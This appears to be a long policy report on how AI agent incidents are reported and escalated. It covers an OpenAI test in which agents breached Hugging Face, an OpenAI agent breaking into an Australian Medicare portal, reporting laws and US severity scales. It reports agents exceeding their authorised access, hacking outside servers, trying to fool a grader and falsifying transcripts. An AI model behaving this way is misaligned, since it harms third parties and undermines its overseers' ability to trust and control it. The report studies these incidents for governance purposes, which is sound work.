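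SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues more broadly that responders should not assume their tools will work on real attack material. They can test the tools beforehand on logs from old incidents. They could also ask commercial providers for an exemption from the safeguards. But the provider would have to verify who was asking, and an attacker who had taken over the company's accounts could make the same request.

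### Why two companies investigated one incident

Even after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, the two companies investigated separately for four days, because each had only part of the evidence.

Hugging Face could see what the intruders did on its servers and at their outside base, but not where they had started. OpenAI could see that agents had taken over an internal service, but nothing about the alert on 19 July at first pointed to Hugging Face. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer asking about its own data, which gave neither company a reason to compare the intruders' methods with OpenAI's tests. The public disclosure also contained no server addresses or account names that other companies could have searched for in their records.

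Three matches eventually linked the inquiries: stolen credentials, the address of an OpenAI research server in Hugging Face's evidence, and the storage account that the agents had used. The credentials are the weakest match because two thieves can steal the same one, and OpenAI itself treats them as showing only that a connection was possible. The server address is much harder to explain as a coincidence, and together with the storage account it leaves little doubt that the incidents were connected.

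Two security teams can compare their cases without showing each other everything. Each uses a shared secret key to calculate fingerprints of the addresses, accounts and credentials in its case, and they exchange only the fingerprints. A match reveals a shared item, while the rest stay private. If the fingerprints were made without a key, an outsider who obtained them could guess common server names and test them. An AI developer should also check the other company's list against its own servers, since they may be the source of an attack rather than another victim.

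### Sharing evidence more widely

A company may not know whom to contact, or may hesitate to give a competitor details of a breach. In January 2025 CISA published its *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* to provide a common reporting route. The JCDC, or Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, is a CISA-led group in which agencies and companies exchange threat information. Under the playbook, a company can voluntarily report an attack on an AI system, or a weakness in one, using a checklist of useful details. CISA analyses the report and can share information with others who need it. The sender marks how widely recipients may share the material, from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone).

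The arrangement relies partly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies some legal protection when they share threat information. Congress let the law lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before reviving it temporarily. Lawyers should therefore check before an emergency that the protection is in force.

If both companies had used this route in July, CISA might have connected their reports. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident and found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI says it told the software's maker about the flaw, but does not mention telling CISA. Staff may see little reason to report a compromise that seems confined to their own systems.

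The October 2026 guidance mostly extends the playbook, adding direct sharing with affected organisations and voluntary reports to the centres at NIST and the NSA. The drawback is that a company has more people to notify during an emergency. It can save time by keeping one dated summary of the known facts and sending each new version to everyone. It should also verify the recipients by call-back, because someone posing as an official could ask for the evidence.

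AI developers also have their own channel through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. Hugging Face was not a member at the time, and many of the organisations that a stray agent might reach are not AI companies. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a wider sharing centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, that would include critical infrastructure.

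### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Responders can also lose their systems to a physical attack on the building that houses those systems. Fortune (2026) reported that at the start of March 2026, Iranian drones directly struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from firefighting caused further damage. According to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, AWS first said that "objects" had caused sparks and fire at one site, and confirmed only later that drones were involved.

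AWS divides each region into availability zones, physically separate data centres that can take over from one another. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, so customers' standard recovery plans failed. The third zone kept running, but some of its services were disrupted because they depended on the damaged two.

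Zones work well against accidents. If each of three zones had a 1% chance of being down on a given day, independently of the others, two or more would be down together on about one day in 3,400. That figure no longer holds when an attacker strikes several sites, because the failures are not independent. To protect against such an attack, customers need a copy in another region, and AWS left them responsible for making one. Emergency communications need the same separation, since a company that ran its chat, logins and backup channel in the UAE region could have lost them together with its servers.

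No single body appears to have coordinated the recovery. AWS repaired its own facilities while working with local authorities, and posted updates on its online dashboard. It expected repairs to take a long time because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Customers had to decide for themselves whether to wait or move their workloads.

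Later that month, drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region a second time, as Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reported on 24 March. AWS did not confirm whether the drones had damaged its buildings, but it helped customers move their work to other regions. Customers with up-to-date copies elsewhere could restart from those, while the rest had to transfer their data out of a failing region. Any of them whose data legally had to stay in the country might have had nowhere to send it.

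## When a company must tell the government, and when it does

No US law clearly required OpenAI to tell the government that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. Laws on cyber incidents mostly require the organisation whose systems were entered to report the attack. Newer laws on AI incidents require the developer to report, but usually only once somebody has been hurt. If an agent enters another organisation's server and injures nobody, its developer may therefore have no duty to report under either kind of law.

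### The main reporting duties

The table compares the main rules as of late November 2026. Internal models are those that a company is still testing or that only its own staff use.

| Rule and status | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Tests and internal models | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Injury or death from a loss of control or stolen weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get round controls | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Office of Emergency Services; law enforcement or a similar authority in the 24-hour case | Covered, but most triggers need physical harm | Up to $1 million per violation |
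| New York RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | State office in the Department of Financial Services | Broadly as in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| US CIRCIA, awaiting a final rule | Substantial cyber incident at a critical infrastructure company; ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom | CISA | Covered only if a system is compromised | Subpoena, then court action |
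| EU AI Act, enforceable against developers of the largest models since 2 August 2026 | Serious harm to people, property, the environment or critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Unclear before a model's release | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | As in the AI Act, with serious cybersecurity breaches named | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | European AI Office | Commitments extend to development | None of its own |
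| EU NIS2 directive, applied through national laws | Significant incident at a covered organisation | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report in a month | National cyber response team or regulator | The cause is irrelevant | Up to €10 million or 2% of turnover for the most important organisations |
| China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures, in force since 1 November 2025 | Incident graded "relatively major" or worse at a network operator | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Cyberspace regulators; also police for critical infrastructure | The cause is irrelevant | Fines under the Cybersecurity Law and related laws |

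SB 53 applies to developers that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from their internal use of models. The public will learn little from these summaries or from the incident reports. CalMatters (2025) reported that nobody can obtain the incident reports through a public records request, and that even legislators' copies may leave out what a company calls a trade secret. The state's first annual summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027.

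New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, which a proposed federal duty would also allow. A company covered by both states' laws will in practice have to meet New York's deadline.

Congress passed CIRCIA, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, in 2022, but its reporting duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) lists missed dates for the rule in October 2025 and May 2026, and CISA then missed another in September. The rule was still under White House review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). CISA estimated that its draft would cover about 316,000 organisations. Until the rule takes effect, most private companies can choose whether to report to CISA, unless another law or a contract requires it.

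Most of these deadlines start when the company discovers an incident or reasonably believes one has occurred. If a company doesn't examine its agents' transcripts, the deadline may therefore never start.

### The July breach under these rules

Hugging Face's duties didn't depend on who or what had attacked it. Under European data protection law, an organisation that loses control of personal data must tell its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the 72 hours start when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, even if its investigation is unfinished, and it can supply the details in stages. Hugging Face had shut the agents out by 13 July, and 72 hours later, on 16 July, it was still working out whether they had reached customer data. If they had reached Europeans' personal data, the company could have owed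 a notice before it was sure they had.

NIS2 would also have required a warning within 24 hours if Hugging Face came within its scope, which depends on the services it provides in the EU. CIRCIA might have required a report within 72 hours if its rule had been in force.

OpenAI's duty to report is less clear. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't apply to the breach. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers its narrow coverage a mistake. Governor Newsom vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53.

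Nobody was hurt, so the injury triggers didn't apply. The deception trigger arguably did, because the METR and Redwood reviewers found that the agents were trying to fool a grader and had falsified parts of some transcripts. But the law also requires the deception to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and a company assessing its own incident can easily decide that it doesn't.

Whether the EU's AI Act required OpenAI to report the breach depends on how much harm the breach caused. Even if the duty applied in July, regulators could not enforce it until August. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which lists cyberattacks among the serious breaches that signatories must report within five days. If the five days began on 20 July, when OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible, they ended on 25 July. The code may not cover tests of unreleased models, but some of the agents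 ran on a model that OpenAI was already selling.

On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI was both the victim and the operator of the attackers, and no rule clearly required it to warn anyone. After 20 July, no rule clearly required either company to tell the police who had been behind the attack. Lawyers at Foley Hoag, also writing on Mondaq, say it is still unclear whether a company must give notice when its AI causes a breach at someone else's facility.

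OpenAI now wants California to close part of this gap. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal that developers monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face breach. As quoted, the proposal would require developers to monitor but not to report, so lawmakers would have to add a reporting requirement.

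### Incidents below the thresholds

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps more systematically in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention, tried them on ten incidents, and compared the criteria with SB 53 and the EU AI Act.

Their main objection to both laws is that a company usually has to report only after confirmed harm. A developer can see that someone has copied its weights, but the harm will probably happen on machines it can't observe. By the time a death or injury can be traced to the theft, it may be too late to intervene. International health rules avoid this problem for a few diseases. For example, a single case of smallpox requires notification regardless of the patient's condition.

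The researchers also criticise assessing each incident on its own. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Most of the incidents might look minor in isolation, but together they suggest a common fault. EU rules require financial companies to combine computer incidents that share a root cause, but neither AI law has a working equivalent.

SB 53 sets very high thresholds for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The financial rules set several lower thresholds, such as more than 10% of users affected or a duration of over 24 hours. Gomez and colleagues picked the incidents and designed the criteria themselves, so their work is more useful for showing how reports can go missing than for estimating how many do.

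### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

OpenAI's agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, on 18 June US time (early on 19 June in Australia). OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on almost 100 pages of government emails and texts, reports that the agent failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then turned to Services Australia, which runs the portal. It read internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

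OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of past agent runs that followed the Hugging Face breach. The company waited another 29 days before emailing a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time. The email came 83 days after the breach it reported. The often-quoted figure of 84 days counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

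OpenAI had a better opportunity to tell the Australian government about the breach. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, in California in early September. OpenAI's security staff had known about the breach for weeks by then. It is unclear whether Altman knew, but the government received no formal notice until after the meeting.

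The email went unread for almost 36 hours because staff checked the inbox once a day. They began validating the flaw on Monday 14 September and confirmed it the next day. Services Australia rated the impact as low, informed the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber and signals intelligence agency), and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. on 15 September. About 34 days passed between OpenAI's documented knowledge of the breach and the shutdown, and OpenAI was responsible for 29 of them.

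Officials were also uneasy about early publicity. On 18 September the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to promise not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York the following week. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that he also called the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable.

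On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his explanation that staff chose the inbox because they thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach technical counterparts. OpenAI had since alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours.

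In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* lists a new regulator, mandatory reporting within a fixed time, and some protection from penalties for companies that report promptly. The reporting deadline is undecided. Officials will also consider making it a crime to fail to prevent a model from causing serious harm. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* says the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

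A strict deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. A 72-hour limit counted from 12 August would have expired on 15 August, and California's 15-day limit on 27 August, so OpenAI would have missed both. But the breach had already gone unnoticed for up to 54 days, which no reporting deadline would have shortened.

### How long other disclosures took

Anthropic took longer to notice its incidents but disclosed them faster once it had. It announced three intrusions on 30 July, a week after it began reviewing its transcripts. The earliest had happened in April, at least three months before the announcement.

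Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website* describes two other OpenAI cases, which the outside research group Transluce identified. An agent tried to break into a University of New Mexico digital library on 25 and 26 May, and the public data site Data USA on 28 May. Neither attempt appears to have succeeded, though the agent flooded the university's server with requests. OpenAI said it had already contacted both organisations when the cases became public in September, almost four months after the events.

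Google and Meta also disclosed unauthorised actions by their agents between July and October, according to TechRadar's contributor. To judge a company's delay, readers need the dates of the event, its discovery and the first notice to the affected party. The date of a blog post is a poor substitute, because the company may have told the victim long before or not at all. OpenAI's September reporting framework sets publication targets, reportedly six business days for incidents ready for disclosure and twelve for those needing a minor investigation. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Services Australia, much longer than either target.

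### Early notice or firm facts

The affected organisation can start protecting itself as soon as it is notified. If OpenAI had written to Services Australia on 12 August, and the agency had responded as quickly as it later did, the portal would have gone offline about four weeks sooner. The agency could also have saved logs that might otherwise have expired, and it knew better than OpenAI which files were sensitive.

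Speed matters more if attackers find the same flaw. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said AI had cut the usual time between a weakness being detected and being exploited from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. He may be overstating the change, but a month's wait would be hard to defend even if the interval were much longer than 10 hours.

The case for waiting to report is that first impressions are often wrong. On 16 July Hugging Face couldn't identify the model that had attacked it, and a guess that the model came from a foreign state could have started a diplomatic dispute. A report with little detail also makes more work for whoever receives it. Services Australia's staff needed a day or two of testing to confirm one flaw, even with OpenAI's description of it.

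Searching more runs makes this worse. OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs. If a search of one billion wrongly flagged one in a million, it would produce 1,000 false warnings, enough to make recipients start ignoring them.

These reasons justify checking a finding for a few hours or days before sending it, but not a month of silence about a server that the company already believes its agent has entered. OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", but Services Australia could have done much of the validation itself, with better access to the server.

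One way to reconcile speed with accuracy is to report in stages. NIS2 requires a brief warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The first message to an affected organisation can be short, but it needs to identify the system, say when the agent was there and what it appears to have done, separate what is confirmed from what is suspected, and give the number of someone who can answer questions. OpenAI's email of 10 September contained much of this, and its worst faults were the date it was sent and the address it was sent to.

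### When a report can be used against the company

A company that reports its own agents may be handing evidence to prosecutors or the victim's lawyers. The criminal risk looks fairly low if nobody meant the agent to break in. Lawyers at Foley Hoag note that the main US computer crime law requires intent. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires knowledge that the access is unauthorised and, for offences involving damage, also intent or recklessness about the damage. The act covers "causing an act to be done", but a court would have to decide which human had the necessary state of mind.

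A civil claim is easier to imagine. Hugging Face, for example, could argue that OpenAI was negligent to switch off safeguards and run hacking tests in a sandbox that leaked. It would also have to show that this negligence caused its losses. A detailed notice would help Hugging Face by showing what OpenAI knew and when.

A simple calculation shows how strong the temptation to stay silent can be. Suppose that an incident will cost the company L in claims and penalties if it becomes known, that it has a probability q of becoming known without a report, and that a company caught hiding it pays an extra penalty P. Reporting costs L. Silence costs q(L + P) on average, so it is cheaper whenever:

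P < L(1 − q)/q

If L is $20 million and the incident has a 10% chance of coming out, the extra penalty must exceed $180 million to make reporting cheaper. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which makes reporting cheaper only if the company thinks the incident has more than a 95% chance of coming out anyway.

Real companies also weigh their reputations, their staff's consciences and the harm that may continue if the victim doesn't know. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, and OpenAI sent it anyway. Still, legislators can't count on every company to do the same.

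Larger fines would help, and so would a higher chance of discovery (q). Outside auditors, whistleblowers and groups such as Transluce all raise that chance. In the example, if it rises from 10% to 50%, the penalty needed falls from $180 million to $20 million.

Australia's planned protection for companies that report promptly would instead reduce the risk of coming forward. It may not go far enough if it covers only government penalties and leaves the victim free to sue. If it is too generous, a careless company could escape the consequences by reporting quickly. International aviation rules partly address this problem by requiring investigators to examine near-misses without assigning blame and leaving questions of fault to a separate process.

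The Medicare notice has not led to a prosecution. The Australian Federal Police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. A report to a technical agency can therefore have different consequences from a complaint to the police, and a company should know which it is making.

Lawyers may also slow the exchange of evidence. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that the October guidance from the US agencies does not address legal privilege, the protection for confidential work with lawyers. The agencies ask companies to give victims timelines and transcripts, which a company's lawyers may want to withhold. The company can reduce the conflict by keeping a factual log for sharing, separate from its lawyers' analysis of fault.

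### Voluntary reports and the first call

Companies have no duty to report most control incidents and near-misses in the United States, so the government relies on voluntary reports. Under the October guidance, these go to two specialist centres, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence at NIST and the Super Intelligence Security Center at the NSA. The reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, since a description of the compromised system alone would leave out the main lesson.

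CISA updated its reporting form on 9 November. The form now uses standard terms for malware, hacking techniques and insider threats, so that analysts can match reports of the same campaign. It suits break-ins better than incidents without hacking, which are a better fit for the specialist centres.

According to Byte Back (2026), the legal protection for companies that share threat information was due to end on 30 September unless Congress extended it again.

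During a live attack, the first call should usually go to the organisation whose systems the agents have entered, which can revoke its own credentials and disconnect its own servers. If lives are at risk, someone else should call the emergency services or law enforcement at the same time. The next call should go to the national cyber agency in the victim's country, and to CISA or the FBI if the company is American. Reports to the specialist centres can wait until responders have stopped the agents.

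The company should telephone, then confirm in writing, and keep trying until a named person acknowledges the message. The Australian Signals Directorate heard of the Medicare breach from Services Australia, five days after OpenAI's email. A direct call from OpenAI could have reached the directorate on the first day. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now aims to ensure "multiple members and aspects of government" know about an incident.

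## How an incident reaches national leaders

After the FBI or CISA receives a company's report, officials must decide whether to tell anyone more senior. Most incidents should go no higher, since a president can do little about an ordinary break-in. A few require decisions that no single agency can make, such as whether to accuse a foreign state. Governments use severity scales to identify these incidents, but they wrote most of the scales with human attackers and damaged public services in mind.

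### From the first call to the President

The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016), known as PPD-41, sets out the American process and names three lead agencies. The Justice Department, through the FBI, collects evidence, tries to identify the attacker and looks for other victims. The Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, provides technical help. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence pulls together what the intelligence agencies know. The attacked company still runs its own recovery, and officials generally let it decide when to tell its customers.

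A company needs to contact only one of the FBI, CISA and the intelligence office, because whichever agency hears first must "rapidly notify" the others. Hugging Face went to law enforcement in July, so the FBI should have passed the report to the other two, but no public account shows whether it did.

Several White House groups rank above the agencies. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) sets out who attends the main group and what it does.

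| Group | Who takes part | When it becomes involved |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Unified Coordination Group | The three lead agencies, departments responsible for affected sectors, sometimes the company | A significant incident needs several agencies at once |
| Cyber Response Group | Senior officials from State, Treasury, Defense, Justice, Energy, the FBI, the CIA, the NSA and others | It meets regularly, follows significant incidents and settles what the coordination group can't |
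| Deputies Committee | Deputy heads of departments | The Cyber Response Group needs guidance from above |
| Principals Committee | Heads of departments | The deputies need a cabinet-level decision |
| National Security Council | The President, as chair | The decision is the President's |

The coordination group does the daily work. Any of the three White House bodies between it and the President can order it to form, and so can two agencies acting together. It must also form when a significant incident affects a company whose failure could have catastrophic regional or national effects. This last rule is the closest the directive comes to an automatic trigger, but somebody first has to judge the incident significant, and the company has to be on an unpublished list that Homeland Security keeps. The 2013 executive order that required the list excluded commercial IT products and consumer IT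 services, so AI developers may be missing from it.

When agencies form a group, each keeps its own powers and staff. The group can only help them act together, and forming it doesn't put anyone in command.

PPD-41 covers any event on a computer network that endangers systems or data, whoever or whatever causes it. It therefore applies when an AI agent breaks into a server, but may not apply when an agent makes unauthorised payments through a working account without compromising any system.

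Parts of the arrangement are out of date. The annex makes the President's Cybersecurity Coordinator, or an equivalent successor, chair of the Cyber Response Group. The White House abolished that post in 2018, and Congress created a National Cyber Director in 2021. CISA has lost roughly a third of its staff, according to The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review*, and is about to review which services it can still provide. A company that asks for technical help may therefore get less than the directive provides for.

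### The six levels

The White House released a severity scale with the directive so that agencies would grade incidents the same way. SecurityWeek's *New Presidential Policy Directive Details U.S. Cyber Incident Response* treats the scale as the answer to the first problem in any national plan, deciding whether an incident needs a national response. The scale covers threats to public health and safety, national and economic security, foreign relations, civil liberties and public confidence.

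| Level | Colour and name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White, baseline | Unconfirmed or inconsequential event |
| 1 | Green, low | Unlikely to affect any of the protected interests |
| 2 | Yellow, medium | May affect them |
| 3 | Orange, high | Likely to have a demonstrable effect on them |
| 4 | Red, severe | Likely to have a significant effect on them, leaving aside public confidence |
| 5 | Black, emergency | Imminent threat to large-scale essential services, the stability of the government or American lives |

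An incident counts as significant from Level 3. Whether it is a matter for an agency or the White House therefore depends on the distinction between "may" and "likely", which two sensible officials could easily draw differently. The scale also covers what the attacker has done so far, from preparing an attack to causing an effect, and what the attacker seems to intend.

Politics can raise an incident's grade. The 2016 theft and leak of Democratic National Committee emails did not stop any power station or hospital from working. Federal Times' *White House issues cyber response policy* reported that Nathaniel Gleicher, a former White House cybersecurity official, still thought the incident would probably be Level 3.

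### The plan that CISA hasn't finished updating

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016 sets out how the directive works in practice. In December 2024 CISA published a draft update, which would apply to incidents at Level 2 and above, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Unveils New National Cyber Incident Response Plan*. Starting at Level 2 would suit AI incidents better than starting at Level 3, because agencies could begin working together while harm was only possible.

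The update doesn't appear to have been finalized or adopted. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) carries a notice that it is "pre-decisional" and doesn't represent the government's final position. The comment period closed on 14 February 2025, and in August 2025 CISA's page about the plan, *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*, still offered only the draft. Officials would therefore use the 2016 plan, which predates AI agents that can break into a company.

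### What the Super Intelligence Force may decide

On 4 October 2026 President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent as members. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff. An AI incident now has a much shorter path to the President than the one through the committees.

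The Force's formal powers look modest. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, lasts 120 days, which would end on 12 February 2027. Under the charter, the Force reviews how companies report incidents and recommends improvements "under existing authorities", according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Michael will design a system for laboratories to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards), according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would enforce the law against any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

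The Force can commission studies, build a reporting channel and advise the President, and its members can use whatever powers their own agencies have. No published document authorizes the Force itself to grade an incident or stop a model, or settles whether the Force or the Cyber Response Group would take charge in a live emergency. Clayton could be part of both, since his office also leads on intelligence under PPD-41.

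The Force has already gone further than giving advice. An Anthropic model was being tested on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, that the department processed none of them, and that Anthropic reported the episode itself. In response, the Force declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Clayton said the government had "immediately told Anthropic" to help those affected and prevent a repeat, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. He also said the Force was considering mandatory reporting. Until a law requires disclosure, compliance depends on companies' wish to stay on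 good terms with the White House, which is probably strong.

The visa application incident would rate Level 1 at most on the US scale, yet it reached officials who answer directly to the President. The Force was new, and the website belonged to the federal government. A worse incident at a private company with less interesting victims might have stayed with the FBI.

The Justice Department has since set up its own task force, which includes the FBI and serves as the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. This should help FBI reports reach the Force, but it also gives officials one more group to keep informed during an emergency.

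### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, manages a scale that grades cyber incidents from Category 6, the mildest, to Category 1. A Category 1 incident is a national emergency that causes sustained disruption of essential services or harms national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life. Ministers then lead the response through COBR (Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms), a crisis committee chaired by the prime minister or another senior minister. The centre normally leads the response to a Category 2 incident but can take it to COBR.

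The lower British categories depend partly on the size of the victim. Hugging Face employs only a few hundred people, so an attack on a similar British company might start at Category 4, which covers serious harm to a medium-sized organisation. Officials could raise the category if they saw a considerable risk to larger organisations or the government. To judge that risk, they would need to know how many others relied on the company's software.

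The EU has no single leader to inform. Member states handle most incidents themselves. Under the NIS2 directive, an incident is "large-scale" if it exceeds one country's capacity to respond or significantly affects at least two countries. National crisis officials coordinate the response to large-scale incidents through the EU-CyCLONe network, which links technical teams with politicians. If political decisions are needed, the country holding the Council presidency can activate the EU's crisis arrangements and bring in ambassadors or ministers. A fault in a widely used AI model would quickly meet the two-country test, but governments would still have to agree on what to do.

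AI developers report to a different body, the European AI Office, so reports of one incident could reach Brussels by two routes, and officials might take a while to connect them. The AI Act also allows an independent scientific panel to send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, whether or not its developer has reported anything.

China has gone furthest in treating AI as a possible national emergency. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas for "mass monitoring and prevention", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Separate guidelines for generative AI services, issued in September 2025, sort security incidents into ten types and four severity levels. The guidelines follow the four phases of China's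 emergency law: preparation, monitoring, response and recovery.

Being on the list doesn't set a threshold, however. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophe is still underdeveloped. The September guidelines are also nonbinding.

Under China's separate rules for cyber incidents, an agency that receives a report of a major incident at critical infrastructure has half an hour to pass it to the national cyberspace and police authorities. The American directive, PPD-41, requires speed but sets no such deadline. Most reporting laws set a deadline only for the company, not for the official who receives the report.

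### Grading the July breach

The US government hasn't published a grade for the Hugging Face breach, if it assigned one. The directive and the scale can still be used to work out a rough grade from what the companies knew on the day Hugging Face disclosed the attack and on the day OpenAI admitted its part.

| Evidence | 16 July | 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacked | Autonomous agents, operator unknown | OpenAI's agents, during a test |
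| Foreign state involved | Possible | Very unlikely |
| Known harm | Stolen credentials and access to internal systems; effect on customers unclear | The same, plus the agents' takeover of a service inside OpenAI |
| Still under way | Over at Hugging Face, unknown elsewhere | Test blocked, but OpenAI had not finished shutting down the model |
| Likely grade | Level 2 | Level 3, or 2 if graders count only Hugging Face's losses |

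Level 2 best fits the incident as it stood on 16 July. Many companies build on models and datasets that Hugging Face hosts, so tampering there might have damaged the wider economy, but nobody had shown that such damage was likely. An official who took very seriously the possibility that a foreign state was involved could have argued for Level 3.

By 21 July, foreign state involvement had largely been ruled out, which lowers the incident's grade. But the public had learned that a leading laboratory's AI agents had attacked another company and that the laboratory had taken a week to find out. That was likely to harm public confidence, which is enough for Level 3 and for the White House groups to become involved. The Democratic National Committee email case supports this, though it also involved foreign relations.

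The grade rises mainly because of how the news would look. OpenAI couldn't yet account for every running version of the model, which is more worrying but has no obvious place on the scale. Considering the attacker's intent doesn't help much either, because the agents were apparently trying to pass a test, which is closer to cheating than to sabotage.

Both dates also fall after Hugging Face had ended the attack on its own systems. On 5 July, when OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service, no outsider had reported any harm. If OpenAI had told an official, the official would probably have rated the takeover Level 1.

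### When harm grows faster than the grade

The scale uses the words "likely" and "imminent," so officials don't have to wait for damage before they apply it. But they have to justify those words to other agencies, and early in an attack the easiest evidence to point to is harm that has already happened.

Suppose that the harm from an attack doubles every d hours, and that officials need R hours after it passes a threshold T to confirm the figures and assemble the people who decide. By the time those people meet, the harm has reached:

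T × 2^(R/d)

Suppose officials call national leaders when the damage reaches $100 million, and the leaders take a day to assemble. If the damage doubles every six hours, it will reach $1.6 billion by the time they meet. For the leaders to meet when the damage is $100 million, officials would have to call them at about $6 million. If the damage doubles only once a week, officials can wait until about $91 million.

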